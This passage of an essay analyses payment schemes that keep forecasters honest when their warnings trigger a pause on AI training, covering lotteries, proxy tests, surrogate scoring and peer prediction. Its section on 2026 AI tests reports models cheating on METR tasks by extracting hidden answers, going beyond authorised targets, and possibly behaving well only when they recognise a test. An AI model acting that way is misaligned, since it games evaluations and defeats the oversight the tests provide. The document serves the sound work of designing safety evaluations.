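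### What the lottery costs

For the forecaster who believes 30%, the payment averages $790, with a standard deviation of about $3,540. After ten alarms, there is a 60% chance that nobody has received anything. If her report alone decides the pause, she can avoid this risk by reporting just under 25%, which guarantees ordinary scoring and costs her only $2.50 on average. Anyone with a mild dislike of risk would do that. On a panel of a hundred, she has less reason to, because one report rarely decides whether the pooled figure reaches the trigger.

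The organiser can reduce the variation with a different formula. Chen and colleagues describe all the payment formulas that keep forecasters honest, and in some of them part of the payment doesn't depend on the draw. For example, the organiser could pay the flat fee of $812.50 after every alarm and apply the twentyfold multiplier only to the difference between the score and the fee. A forecaster who reported 30% would receive $2,762.50 if training continued safely and owe $5,237.50 if harm followed. Her average is still $790, and the standard deviation falls to about $830. However, the organiser would have to collect debts from forecasters just after a disaster, or take deposits in advance.

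With the simpler formula, the organiser needs enough money to cover the largest possible bill. That bill grows as developers make the exemption rarer, while the added risk shrinks:

| Chance that training continues after an alarm | Score multiplied by | Largest bill for 100 forecasters | Added risk if the true probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $500,000 | 6 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 | $1 million | 3 percentage points |
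| 5% | 20 | $2 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | $10 million | 0.3 percentage points |

If all hundred forecasters believe and report 30%, the average bill is $79,000 in every row. But the largest possible bill grows without limit as the chance of an exemption approaches zero, and the organiser has to be able to pay it, so the budget limits how rare the exemption can be. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance a budget allows by dividing the largest unadjusted payment by the budget. An organiser with $500,000 could therefore set the chance no lower than 20%.

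A market would be cheaper, because it pays the group only for its total improvement on an opening forecast. But traders who make the forecast worse owe money, and dividing by the chance of continuing multiplies their debts too. Wang and Pfeiffer solve this by having traders buy contracts up front, so they can lose only what they paid. With a 5% chance of continuing, a contract would pay $20 if training continued and harm followed, so a buyer who paid 30 cents would break even on average if the risk of harm were 30%. Traders can buy any number of contracts, so no one can know the organiser's maximum bill in advance, and Wang and Pfeiffer suggest bringing in outside insurers to carry the liability.

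The added risk is the most serious drawback. The table assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, so a 5% chance of going ahead with a 30% risk adds 1.5 percentage points. If the harm is a billion-dollar cyberattack, each alarm then adds $15 million of expected damage. With Abaluck's example of an incident that kills at least a million people, it adds at least 15,000 expected deaths. Developers could make exemptions rarer when the forecast is higher, but an 80% forecast would need an exemption chance of about 1.6% to add the same risk as a 25% forecast with a 5% chance. The largest possible bill would then be about $6.4 million.

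### Whether anyone would keep the promise

Chen and colleagues doubt that decision makers would honour such a lottery. In one of their examples, a manager would have to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Many AI developers, however, would be glad of a reason to keep training, so they would need an outside body to run the draw. The pressure to overrule it would come from governments, employees and the public, who would have just learned that a panel put the risk of disaster at 30%.

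Forecasters will anticipate that pressure. Suppose a single forecaster's belief is 30%, and she suspects that developers may pause even when the draw requires them to continue, while the organiser still divides by 5%. Honest reporting then earns her less than $790 on average, while reporting just under the trigger earns her $787.50. If she sees even about a 0.3% chance of such a pause, she does better by staying under the trigger. For someone whose belief is 60%, that chance would have to be about 16%. The version with the $812.50 fee is much more robust, because however much she doubts the draw, she does better reporting above the trigger exactly when her belief is above it, though doubt would still weaken her incentive to report precisely.

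A defender of the lottery could say that better forecasts will prevent more harm than the exemptions cause. Suppose the panel raises the alarm in 80% of dangerous cases without a lottery. If developers ignore 5% of alarms under the lottery, the panel has to raise the alarm in more than about 84% of dangerous cases for total harm to fall. That improvement is fairly small, but nobody seems to have measured whether a lottery would produce it.

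The closest evidence comes from simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), which trained software agents to forecast the contents of two urns. A simulated decision maker then picked one urn. When it chose partly at random, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always chose the urn with the better forecast, they learned to manipulate it, but its decisions were still often surprisingly good. Honest forecasts may therefore improve decisions less than one would expect, although choosing between urns is very different from a panel deciding whether to stop an industry.

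The lottery seems defensible for losses that society can absorb, if it improves the panel enough. It is very hard to defend when a million people could die, and it is hard to imagine a government letting developers continue because of a draw. Scoring also fails if the harm would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Forecasters could then collect only if the harm didn't happen, so they would earn the most by reporting a probability of zero.

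Some methods avoid randomising. Chen and colleagues suggest asking one expert to recommend an action and giving her a stake in the result. For example, developers could pay her $750 if she recommends a pause. If she doesn't, they would pay her $1,000 if no harm occurs and nothing if it does. She would then recommend a pause exactly when she puts the risk above 25%. This method works for a single expert, and it tells developers what she recommends but not what probability she puts on harm. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts of a proxy instead. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) also lists joint scores that sum to zero across competing forecasters, which can remove their reason to steer developers towards predictable actions. But those scores still need an outcome, so they can't score a forecast that causes a pause.

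### Exempting one site or delaying the pause

The lottery could exempt part of the work from the pause instead of all of it. Suppose training takes place at twenty sites, and after every alarm nineteen stop and one, chosen by lot, continues. If the sites contribute equally and independently to a 30% annual risk, each carries about 1.8%. The average added risk is then close to that of the original lottery, but no draw leaves the whole industry running.

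This also solves the payment problem. Each forecaster makes a separate forecast for every site, with $50 a point at stake on each. Every site has a 5% chance of continuing, so the organiser multiplies the stake on the one that does by twenty, which brings it back to $1,000 a point. Forecasters get paid after every alarm, and the total bill never exceeds $100,000.

The drawback is that the organiser observes only harm that someone can trace to a single site. The organiser could not observe danger from developers racing each other once nineteen of them had stopped. A single outcome is also weak evidence about such small risks. If one forecaster puts a site's risk at 2% and another at 4%, both expect a harmless year, and the organiser would need many alarms to tell which forecaster is better.

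Sites could also stop one at a time in random order, which lets the organiser compare running and stopped sites on the same date. The stops need to follow each other quickly for this to be much of a pause. If one of twelve sites stops immediately and another stops each week, about 11% of the year's training still goes ahead, compared with 46% if they stop monthly.

With a random delay, everyone stops training, but on a date drawn at random from the next 36 days. The average delay is 18 days, or about 5% of a year, so with a steady 30% annual risk the added danger is again a little under two percentage points. The delay lets the organiser score forecasts about short periods. Training has a one-in-four chance of lasting beyond day 27, so a forecast of harm within 27 days earns four times its usual score if the drawn date is after day 27, and nothing otherwise. A fixed delay would make this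 multiplication unnecessary, but developers who knew the date might rush to do their riskiest work before it.

The questions should be about harm before the pause begins. Questions about the effect of a pause that starts later are harder to answer, because forecasters would have to consider every way the world might have changed by then. Karger and colleagues make this point about a mandate due in a year's time.

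Delaying the pause gives no outcomes after day 36, so forecasters have no more reason to be honest about later months than if the pause had been immediate. If the panel fears that the system will become dangerous in month eight, the delay adds little risk but also provides no evidence about whether the panel was right.

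## Scoring a substitute outcome that survives the pause

Lotteries and delays produce outcomes only because some dangerous training goes ahead. If the harm is too serious to allow that, developers can pause after every alarm. The organiser can then score forecasts against a *proxy*, a substitute for the target event that the organiser can still measure after a pause. For example, forecasters' pay could depend on whether the paused system later fails a safety test.

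### Choosing the proxy

The organiser must be able to observe the proxy whether or not training pauses, and must know how often it appears with and without the harm. Forecasters must not be able to influence it. Every obvious candidate has trouble meeting at least one of these conditions.

A test of the frozen system is the easiest to arrange, because developers keep the system and testers can run it at any time during the pause. But the panel forecast the harm from twelve more months of training, and a test of the frozen system measures only what training had produced by the first day of the pause. If the danger would have come from a system trained in month eight, the frozen system could pass every test. Developers also control access to the system, so a forecaster who works for a developer might be able to influence the result.

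Precursor incidents are smaller accidents of the same kind, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network. A pause can't undo past incidents, but forecasters already know about the published ones, so the organiser could ask how many unpublished incidents from the three months before the pause will come to light within a year. The pause might still affect the answer by giving investigators more time to look.

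If only some developers pause, the organiser can track accidents at the others. These are real outcomes, but the developers who refused to pause may be more careless than those who agreed. They will also have heard the warning, and if they add safeguards in response, a year without accidents among them is weak evidence of what would have happened without the warning.

The organiser could also ask independent adjudicators to study the evidence a year later and estimate how likely the harm had been. The adjudicators could consider things no test covers, such as the developers' plans for month eight, but their judgement might be wrong.

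Scoring forecasts on an early test result lets the organiser pay forecasters within weeks, so the method works even for a harm that would leave no one to make or receive payment.

### Forecasting a sealed test result

Wang and Pfeiffer propose that the decision maker obtain some evidence of their own, keep it secret, and pay forecasters to predict it.

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the AI system before the panel meets and seals the result. If continued training would lead to harm, the test is positive 80% of the time (a false-negative rate of 20%). If training would be harmless, the test is still positive 10% of the time (the false-positive rate). So if the risk of harm is q, the probability of a positive result is 0.1 + 0.7q.

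Forecasters then take turns reporting the chance of a positive result, and each sees the previous report. Suppose the opening forecast is 24%, which corresponds to a 20% risk of harm. The first forecaster's evidence raises her estimate of the risk to 30%, so she moves the forecast to 31%. The second has further evidence, puts the risk at 50% and moves the forecast to 45%.

After the last report, the organiser opens the result and pays each forecaster their forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score. At $1,000 a point, a positive result earns the first forecaster about $102 and the second about $174. If the result is negative, the first owes about $39 and the second about $106.

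Finally, the organiser combines the last forecast with the test result. A 50% risk becomes about 89% after a positive result and 18% after a negative one, so with a 25% trigger, developers pause only after a positive result. Because the pause doesn't affect anyone's score, developers can follow a fixed rule without giving forecasters a financial reason to manipulate it.

Forecasters have to remember to predict the test result rather than the harm, which is easy to get wrong. In Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example, an agent receives a favourable signal that is right two-thirds of the time and reports 67%, the chance that the action will succeed if the odds were even beforehand. But the test is the decision maker's signal, which is also right only two-thirds of the time. The chance that it is favourable is therefore five-ninths, or about 56%, and reporting that number would earn the highest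 expected reward.

An organiser with no evidence of their own can get it from an adviser who receives a share of the decision maker's reward and so benefits from a good decision. The earlier payment of $750 for a pause, or $1,000 if training continues without harm, would give an adviser this motive. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest getting the evidence from two people. The organiser pays them for agreeing with each other but penalises blind agreement. In both versions, the people supplying the evidence must not collude with the forecasters.

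Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version with a sealed signal on software agents. After about five million rounds, the simulated decision maker chose as well as a statistical model that had all the agents' information. But it learned to interpret the forecasts by seeing how its choices turned out, whereas the organiser of a pause must know the test's error rates from the start. Wang and Pfeiffer left experiments with people to later work.

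### Correcting for the test's mistakes

The organiser may prefer to ask about harm directly, because the trigger is a probability of harm. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, simply replace the outcome in the quadratic formula with the proxy:

reward = 1 − (p − z)²

Here z is the value of the proxy, which can be a yes-or-no result or a probability. Honest reporting is provably the single best strategy exactly when the proxy equals the true probability on average. The proxy can be very noisy, as long as it isn't systematically too high or too low.

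The laboratory's test doesn't meet this condition. It is positive 13.5% of the time when the risk of harm is 5%, and only 52% when the risk is 60%. Forecasters would report the chance of a positive test instead of their belief about the risk, so anyone who put the risk above about 21% would report more than 25%.

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct the payments for these errors. Let S₁ be the ordinary payment for a report if the harm occurs, and S₀ the payment if it doesn't. The organiser needs a payment A for a positive test and a payment B for a negative one that give the same averages:

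0.8A + 0.2B = S₁

0.1A + 0.9B = S₀

The top line covers cases where training would have led to harm, and the bottom line covers cases where it wouldn't. Multiplying the top line by 0.9 and the bottom line by 0.2, then subtracting, gives 0.7A = 0.9S₁ − 0.2S₀. The same method gives 0.7B = 0.8S₀ − 0.1S₁. For any false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b, the payments are

A = [(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀] / (1 − a − b)

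B = [(1 − b)S₀ − aS₁] / (1 − a − b).

| Report | Payment if the test is positive | Payment if the test is negative | Average if training would have led to harm | Average if it would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$160 | $1,126 | $97.50 | $997.50 |
| 30% | $396 | $967 | $510 | $910 |
| 60% | $897 | $611 | $840 | $640 |

The last two columns match the ordinary payments, even though the organiser never learns which of them applies. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% therefore expects $790 from an honest report whether or not training pauses, and gains nothing by shifting her forecast above or below the trigger. Her payment has a standard deviation of about $264, compared with $183 under ordinary scoring and about $3,540 under the simplest lottery.

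The organiser can avoid negative payments by adding $286 to each payment, which limits the total for a hundred forecasters to about $157,000. Forecasters must receive the $286 whether or not training pauses, because paying it only after a pause would reward them for triggering one.

A poor test makes the payments much more extreme. With a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 50%, a forecaster who reported 30% would receive $2,510 after a negative result and owe $1,490 after a positive one. If the two rates add up to 100%, the test is positive equally often with and without the harm, so no formula can make it useful.

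The correction also requires that a forecaster have no evidence about the test result beyond her evidence about the harm. Suppose she puts the risk at 30%, but she has seen the laboratory's practice runs and expects a 60% chance of a positive result. Her best report is then (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 71%. The laboratory therefore has to keep practice results from the panel.

### Where the error rates come from

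Ideally, the laboratory would measure its test's error rates on earlier systems whose outcomes it knows. But serious incidents are rare. If the test caught eight out of ten, the estimated false-negative rate would be 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The laboratory can't estimate that rate this way for a disaster that has never happened.

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) show how to estimate error rates without outcomes when the proxy is another forecaster's yes-or-no answer. Suppose harm follows in 20% of a large set of similar questions, and forecasters' answers have the same error rates as the laboratory's test. A randomly chosen forecaster will answer yes on 24% of the questions, two will both answer yes on 13.6%, and three will all answer yes on about 10.3%. The organiser can calculate the error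 rates and the overall frequency of harm from these three figures, as long as it is clear whether harm occurs more or less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues later tested the approach on 14 sets of human forecasts. Its scores reflected the forecasters' true accuracy better than scores from other methods that don't use outcomes. But the method needs many similar questions and forecasters whose errors are independent, and a panel deciding on one pause may have neither. If all hundred forecasters rely on the same flawed study, they will look accurate because they agree.

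Suppose the organiser uses a false-positive rate of 10%, but the true rate during a pause is 20%, perhaps because testers use the extra months to find unusual prompts that make even harmless systems fail. A forecaster who expects this change and believes the risk is 30% will score best by reporting 40%. Forecasters who expect it and put the risk above 12.5% will report more than the agreed threshold of 25%, so the panel could trigger a pause at half that level of risk.

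Forecasters who don't know about the change will still report honestly, and Witkowski and colleagues think forecasters are perhaps unlikely to know a proxy's bias. Even so, the organiser would pay the wrong people, because a forecaster who mistakenly reported 40% would earn $10 more on average than one who correctly reported 30%.

If the organiser uses the test only after a pause and scores real outcomes otherwise, the test's error can give forecasters a reason to under-report. Someone who believed the probability was 30%, and whose report alone decided whether to pause, could expect at most $760 by triggering the pause but $787.50 by reporting just under 25%. Paying on the test in every case is therefore safer. Real outcomes from the cases without a pause can still help check the error rates, but like the panel's track record, they leave out the systems that worry the panel most.

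Sealing the result before the panel reports prevents a later change in testing methods from affecting payments. It also excludes anything learned during the pause.

### Asking adjudicators what would have happened

Adjudicators can give a probability instead of a yes or no, so the organiser could use that probability as z in Witkowski and colleagues' formula. But if the organiser also scored real outcomes whenever training continued, this method would reward forecasters extra for causing a pause.

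Suppose a forecaster puts the probability at 30%, and she expects the adjudicators' estimate to average 30% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An honest report then earns her $990 on average after a pause, compared with $790 if training continues. She earns more after a pause because the adjudicators' estimate will be near 30%, whereas a real outcome is always 0 or 1.

The organiser can remove this $200 reward by using the adjudicators' estimate j to weight the two ordinary payments:

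payment = j × S₁ + (1 − j) × S₀

If the adjudicators say 30%, a report of 30% earns 0.3 × $510 + 0.7 × $910, which is $790. Honest reporting is still best if their estimates are right on average, and the forecaster no longer expects to gain from the pause.

If the adjudicators' estimates aren't right on average, the payment rewards forecasters for predicting the adjudicators' opinion. Someone who believes 40% but expects the adjudicators to say 20% will do best by reporting 20%. Adjudicators could easily estimate too low after a quiet year, when the alarm may seem foolish, even though a fully effective pause would have made the year quiet whether or not the alarm was justified. They could also defer to the forecasting panel, so the organiser should give them the evidence without the forecasts. The adjudicators' fee shouldn't depend on their answer, and nobody who made a forecast should be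 an adjudicator.

To check the adjudicators for bias, the organiser could mix in cases where training had continued, with the outcomes removed from the files. If harm followed in 10% of those cases and the adjudicators' estimates averaged 30%, forecasters would have good reason to expect inflated estimates after a pause too. Detecting a small bias would take many cases.

An estimate can sometimes be more useful than an outcome for identifying good forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues rescored forecasts on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Instead of real outcomes, they used a proxy, the average forecast moved away from 50%, so that an average of 30% became about 16%. They took pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions and checked how often each scoring method identified the better one. With 30 questions, they estimate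 that the proxy was right 73% of the time and real outcomes 82%. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because individual outcomes are noisy.

That is encouraging for a panel that may raise only one alarm. But the experiment used existing forecasts, so it couldn't test whether people would report honestly if their pay depended on the proxy.

Two later experiments come closer to testing this. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025) reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that people estimated unlikely events more accurately under proxy scoring than when simply asked, and about as accurately as under the quadratic rule with real outcomes. In a 2018 experiment by Court and colleagues, people predicted the box office revenue of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median prediction. They did better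 than random guessing, but were much more accurate on other questions that the experimenters scored against actual outcomes. Lehmann cautions that those questions may have been easier.

### AI tests of 2026 as proxies

METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, would be a natural proxy. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose the organiser had asked whether METR would put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 40 hours or more.

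METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted cheating. METR (2026) found that the model sometimes broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. Discarding them also lost data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

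Using the corrected payments from before, the choice of rule would have moved $857 per forecaster:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | Payment for a report of 80% | Payment for a report of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | $274 | $1,046 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | $1,131 | $189 |
| As success | More than 270 hours | $1,131 | $189 |

The organiser could prevent a dispute by naming METR's standard rule in the question, but this might make the proxy worse at indicating danger. A system that cheats to reach its goal may be more dangerous than one that doesn't, yet the standard rule gives it a shorter time horizon. The false-negative rate could therefore be highest for the systems that most need a pause. METR also believes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the organiser would have to fix those in advance.

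Tests can also become too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because there weren't enough tasks the model couldn't do.

Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to exploit software flaws, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3 and notes that results can depend on how testers set up the system, including whether it has persistent memory.

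If every new system scores close to 100%, a pass mark can't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. The false-positive rate is then 100% and the false-negative rate is zero, so the correction formula divides by zero. The payments become erratic well before that. For example, if all dangerous systems and 90% of harmless ones pass, a report of 30% earns $510 if the system passes and $4,510 if it fails.

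Test makers can add harder tasks, as METR did in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. But a forecaster who made a prediction in June would then be scored on a different test in December. The organiser could have the harder tasks written before the panel reports and keep them sealed, so forecasters would know which version will count without seeing the tasks.

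The November update also found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. If causing the harm would take that kind of judgement, scores on tasks that a computer can check may rise without the danger increasing much, which would raise the false-positive rate.

A system might also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a harder problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result could reflect a real improvement, but a model that recognised the test and held back would get the same result.

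Suppose half of the dangerous systems that would otherwise fail the laboratory's test recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The false-negative rate then rises from 20% to 60%. If the organiser still uses 20% when scoring, a forecaster who expects this and believes the risk is 30% will get her best expected score by reporting about 13%. She would do best by reporting 25% or more only if she believed the risk was above 58%.

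Records of ordinary use from before the pause may be a better proxy than repeated tests, because the system had less reason to think anyone was testing it. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the system recognised it every time. An outside body would need to copy the records before the panel reports, so that neither the developers nor any forecaster they employ could alter them.

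## Peer prediction: paying a report by how well it predicts other reports

If no test, incident record or adjudicator is a good enough proxy, the organiser can still use the panel's own reports. A pause can't cancel those, because the forecasters have already made them. Peer prediction pays each forecaster according to how well her report predicts another forecaster's.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for product reviews, journal refereeing and admissions committees, where there is often no outcome to score against. One of their cases resembles the pause. A committee member who can veto a student can always make her rating match the outcome by giving a bad rating, so she shouldn't be paid for that match. Paying her for how well her rating predicts a colleague's avoids the problem. The panel's organiser could pay everyone on the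 day they report, and the payment would be the same whether or not training paused.

### Why the organiser shouldn't simply pay for agreement

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a computer game in which two players label the same image and earn a reward if they choose the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to answer "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably can't tell lynx species apart.

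Miller and colleagues give a numerical example of the same problem. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the website pays her for matching the next review, she will hide her bad experience.

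Their solution is to convert each review into the prediction that an honest buyer with that experience would make. A bad review counts as a 54% forecast that the next review will be good, and a good review as a 71% forecast. The website scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. At the running example's rates, a buyer who had a bad experience expects $751 from saying so and $720 from claiming a good one. She does better by being honest even though she thinks the next buyer will probably disagree with her. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the website to convert her review correctly.

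### A panel with high and low signals

A forecaster's *signal* is the private evidence that the organiser wants her to reveal. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han and Tao, 2025) gives an example in which a hundred people each receive a high or low signal. On the panel, a high signal would be evidence that continued training is dangerous.

Before seeing any evidence, everyone thinks that each forecaster has a two-thirds chance of receiving a high signal. A forecaster who receives a high signal puts the chance that a given peer also has one at 80%. A forecaster who receives a low signal puts that chance at 40%. The scheme assumes a *common prior*, meaning that all forecasters start from the same probabilities and differ only in the signals they have received. The organiser also has to know these probabilities.

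The organiser asks each forecaster to report "high" or "low". A report of "high" counts as an 80% forecast that a peer will say "high", and a report of "low" counts as a 40% forecast. Han and Tao score these with a version of the quadratic rule that doubles the squared error:

reward = 1 − 2(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the peer says "high" and 0 if the peer says "low".

| Report | Reward if the peer says "high" | Reward if the peer says "low" | Average after a high signal | Average after a low signal |
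|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| "Low" | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The last two columns assume that the peer is honest. After a high signal, a report of "high" earns 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68, while "low" earns 0.36. After a low signal, "low" earns 0.52 and "high" earns 0.20. So nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else reports truthfully, which makes honesty a *truthful equilibrium*. High signals are twice as common as low ones, so an honest forecaster earns 0.627 on average, or $627.

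Miller and colleagues compare each report with one other person's. Han and Tao average the reward over all 99 others, which keeps the expected payment the same but makes the actual payment depend less on any one peer.

The scheme can also pay forecasters to gather evidence. A forecaster who gathers none does best by always saying "high", which earns 0.52. Evidence is therefore worth about $107 to her at $1,000 a point. If gathering it costs $500, the organiser can cover that by multiplying every payment by five, and honest reporting will still be her best strategy. Miller and colleagues suggest also scaling up payments to counter conflicts of interest. At the original rate, a forecaster with a low signal loses $320 by saying "high", so she would lie if she stood to gain more than $320 from the lie in some other way.

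The organiser still has to turn a hundred reports of "high" or "low" into a probability of harm. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and, as in the product example, forecasters receive high signals 85% of the time if training would lead to harm and 45% of the time if it wouldn't. If 67 forecasters report "high", the probability of harm is about 16%. If 68 do, it is about 57%. One report can change the result this much because the calculation treats every signal as independent evidence. If many forecasters have read the same study, one more report should change the probability much less, and the organiser could order a pause because it wrongly assumed the signals were independent.

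### When a forecaster knows something the others don't

With Han and Tao's payments, "high" is the better answer whenever a forecaster expects more than 60% of her peers to say "high". Under the common prior, honest forecasters expect 80% of their peers to say "high" after a high signal and 40% after a low one, so the honest answer is the better one in both cases.

Suppose one forecaster has seen an unpublished test in which a system sabotaged its own safeguards. Her evidence points to danger, but she doubts many others have seen anything like it, so she expects only 30% of them to report "high". Honestly reporting "high" would earn her $80 on average, while reporting "low" would earn her $560, so the scheme pays her to withhold a warning that developers can't get from anyone else.

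Miller and colleagues recognise that private information of this kind can distort reports. They propose letting people report any unusual beliefs about how others will answer, preferably before they see the evidence, so the organiser can calculate their payments correctly. That would help with a forecaster who has always thought her colleagues too relaxed, but it would help less with the sabotage test, because she couldn't have described how the test would change her expectations before she learned of it.

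A website can estimate the prior for ordinary products from thousands of past reviews, but a panel making its first decision about a pause has no such history. Lehmann also notes that data from earlier studies show that people often start from very different priors. Under the Bayesian truth serum, forecasters predict each other's answers, so the organiser doesn't need to know the prior.

### What happens when everyone gives the same answer

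Suppose all hundred forecasters say "high" whatever their evidence. Each earns 0.92, compared with an average of 0.627 for honest reports, and anyone who switches to "low" gets only 0.28. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they know and nobody gains by switching alone. Everyone saying "low" is another, and it pays each forecaster 0.68, which is also more than the honest average. The organiser would spend $92,000 on a unanimous "high" that contains no information, compared with about $62,700 for honest reports. Han and Tao show that a group can profit from such an agreement without recruiting the whole panel.

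Panelists earn the most here by all reporting "high", because high signals are common. If the figures for high and low were swapped, they would earn the most by all reporting "low". A panel assessing a danger that few people expect to see evidence of could therefore earn the most by agreeing that nothing is wrong.

Miller and colleagues thought that people would probably settle on honesty, because they might be unable to communicate or might prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in an online experiment with 1,988 players and 861 games, using a more general version of the mechanism developed by Jurca and Faltings.

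In each round, the players played the role of children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. Each child got either M&M's or gummy bears, and the chance of M&M's was 20% at one type of house and 70% at the other. Each player privately saw their own sweet and could then claim to have received either kind. Their reward depended on their own claim and the other players' claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of everyone's earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus their average reward.

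| Payment scheme | Expected reward if all are honest | Reward if all give the same answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay best | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Three players, equal pay for either match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimity gives each player a reason to switch | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
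| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| One player, flat payment | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the first version, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, and at most about 5% ended with everyone honest. The second version made it harder to guess which answer the others would choose. More players started out honest. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55%, and players who noticed this began to claim them every time. Some said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately.

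As intended, few groups in the two four-player versions coordinated on a fixed set of answers. But removing the reward for empty agreement didn't make groups honest. Only 20% of players were honest throughout in the third version, and 16% in the fourth. More than half of the players in the third version used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated payments rewarded.

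The flat payment did best in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment, because players who received it also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Lehmann adds that players had many rounds to learn to coordinate, and that honesty took no effort because they only had to name the sweet in front of them. Forecasting AI risk takes a lot of work, and a flat payment gives forecasters no reason to do it.

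A panel that meets once would have less chance to learn than these players did, but its members might know each other and could agree on an answer beforehand. The players were strangers and found an arrangement without speaking, so it's hard to be confident that professional forecasters would fail to find one.

### Penalising agreement across different questions

One remedy is to check whether forecasters' answers match even when they are answering different questions. Two people who always say "high" will match on the same question, but one person's answer will also match the other's answer to a different question. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this idea in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to questions with more possible answers in 2016, with a mechanism called Correlated Agreement.

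In the mechanism described in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), the organiser picks a bonus question and a penalty question. A forecaster gains a point if she and a peer agree on the bonus question, and loses a point if her answer to the bonus question matches the peer's answer to the penalty question. The organiser repeats this for different pairs of questions and averages the results.

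With the signals from Han and Tao's example, two honest forecasters agree on the same question 73.3% of the time. If the questions are independent, their answers to different questions match 55.6% of the time because "high" is common. Their average score is the difference between these two rates, about 0.178. If everyone always says "high", both rates are 100% and the score is zero. Random answers also score zero on average.

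A forecaster who is the only one to misreport also gets a lower average score. After a low signal, reporting "low" has a 60% chance of matching the peer on the same question and a 33.3% chance on a different one, for an average score of 0.267. Reporting "high" has chances of 40% and 66.7%, for an average score of −0.267. Unlike a scheme that rewards simple agreement, this one gives an honest minority view a higher reward than an honest popular one.

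Han and Tao note that every known mechanism in which honesty is the best-paid equilibrium needs the same people to answer several similar, independent questions. A panel deciding on one pause answers only one. Without other questions to compare, the organiser can't tell how often the forecasters would agree regardless of the question.

### Could related questions fill the gap?

The organiser could create more questions by asking about different months, developers or kinds of harm. Dividing the year into months is the easiest approach but probably the worst, because much of a forecaster's evidence would be about AI training in general and would affect all twelve answers. In the extreme case where each forecaster has one signal for the whole year, honest forecasters would agree across months as often as they do within one. The penalty would then cancel the entire reward, and forecasters would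 earn no more by reporting honestly than by all giving the same answer regardless of their evidence.

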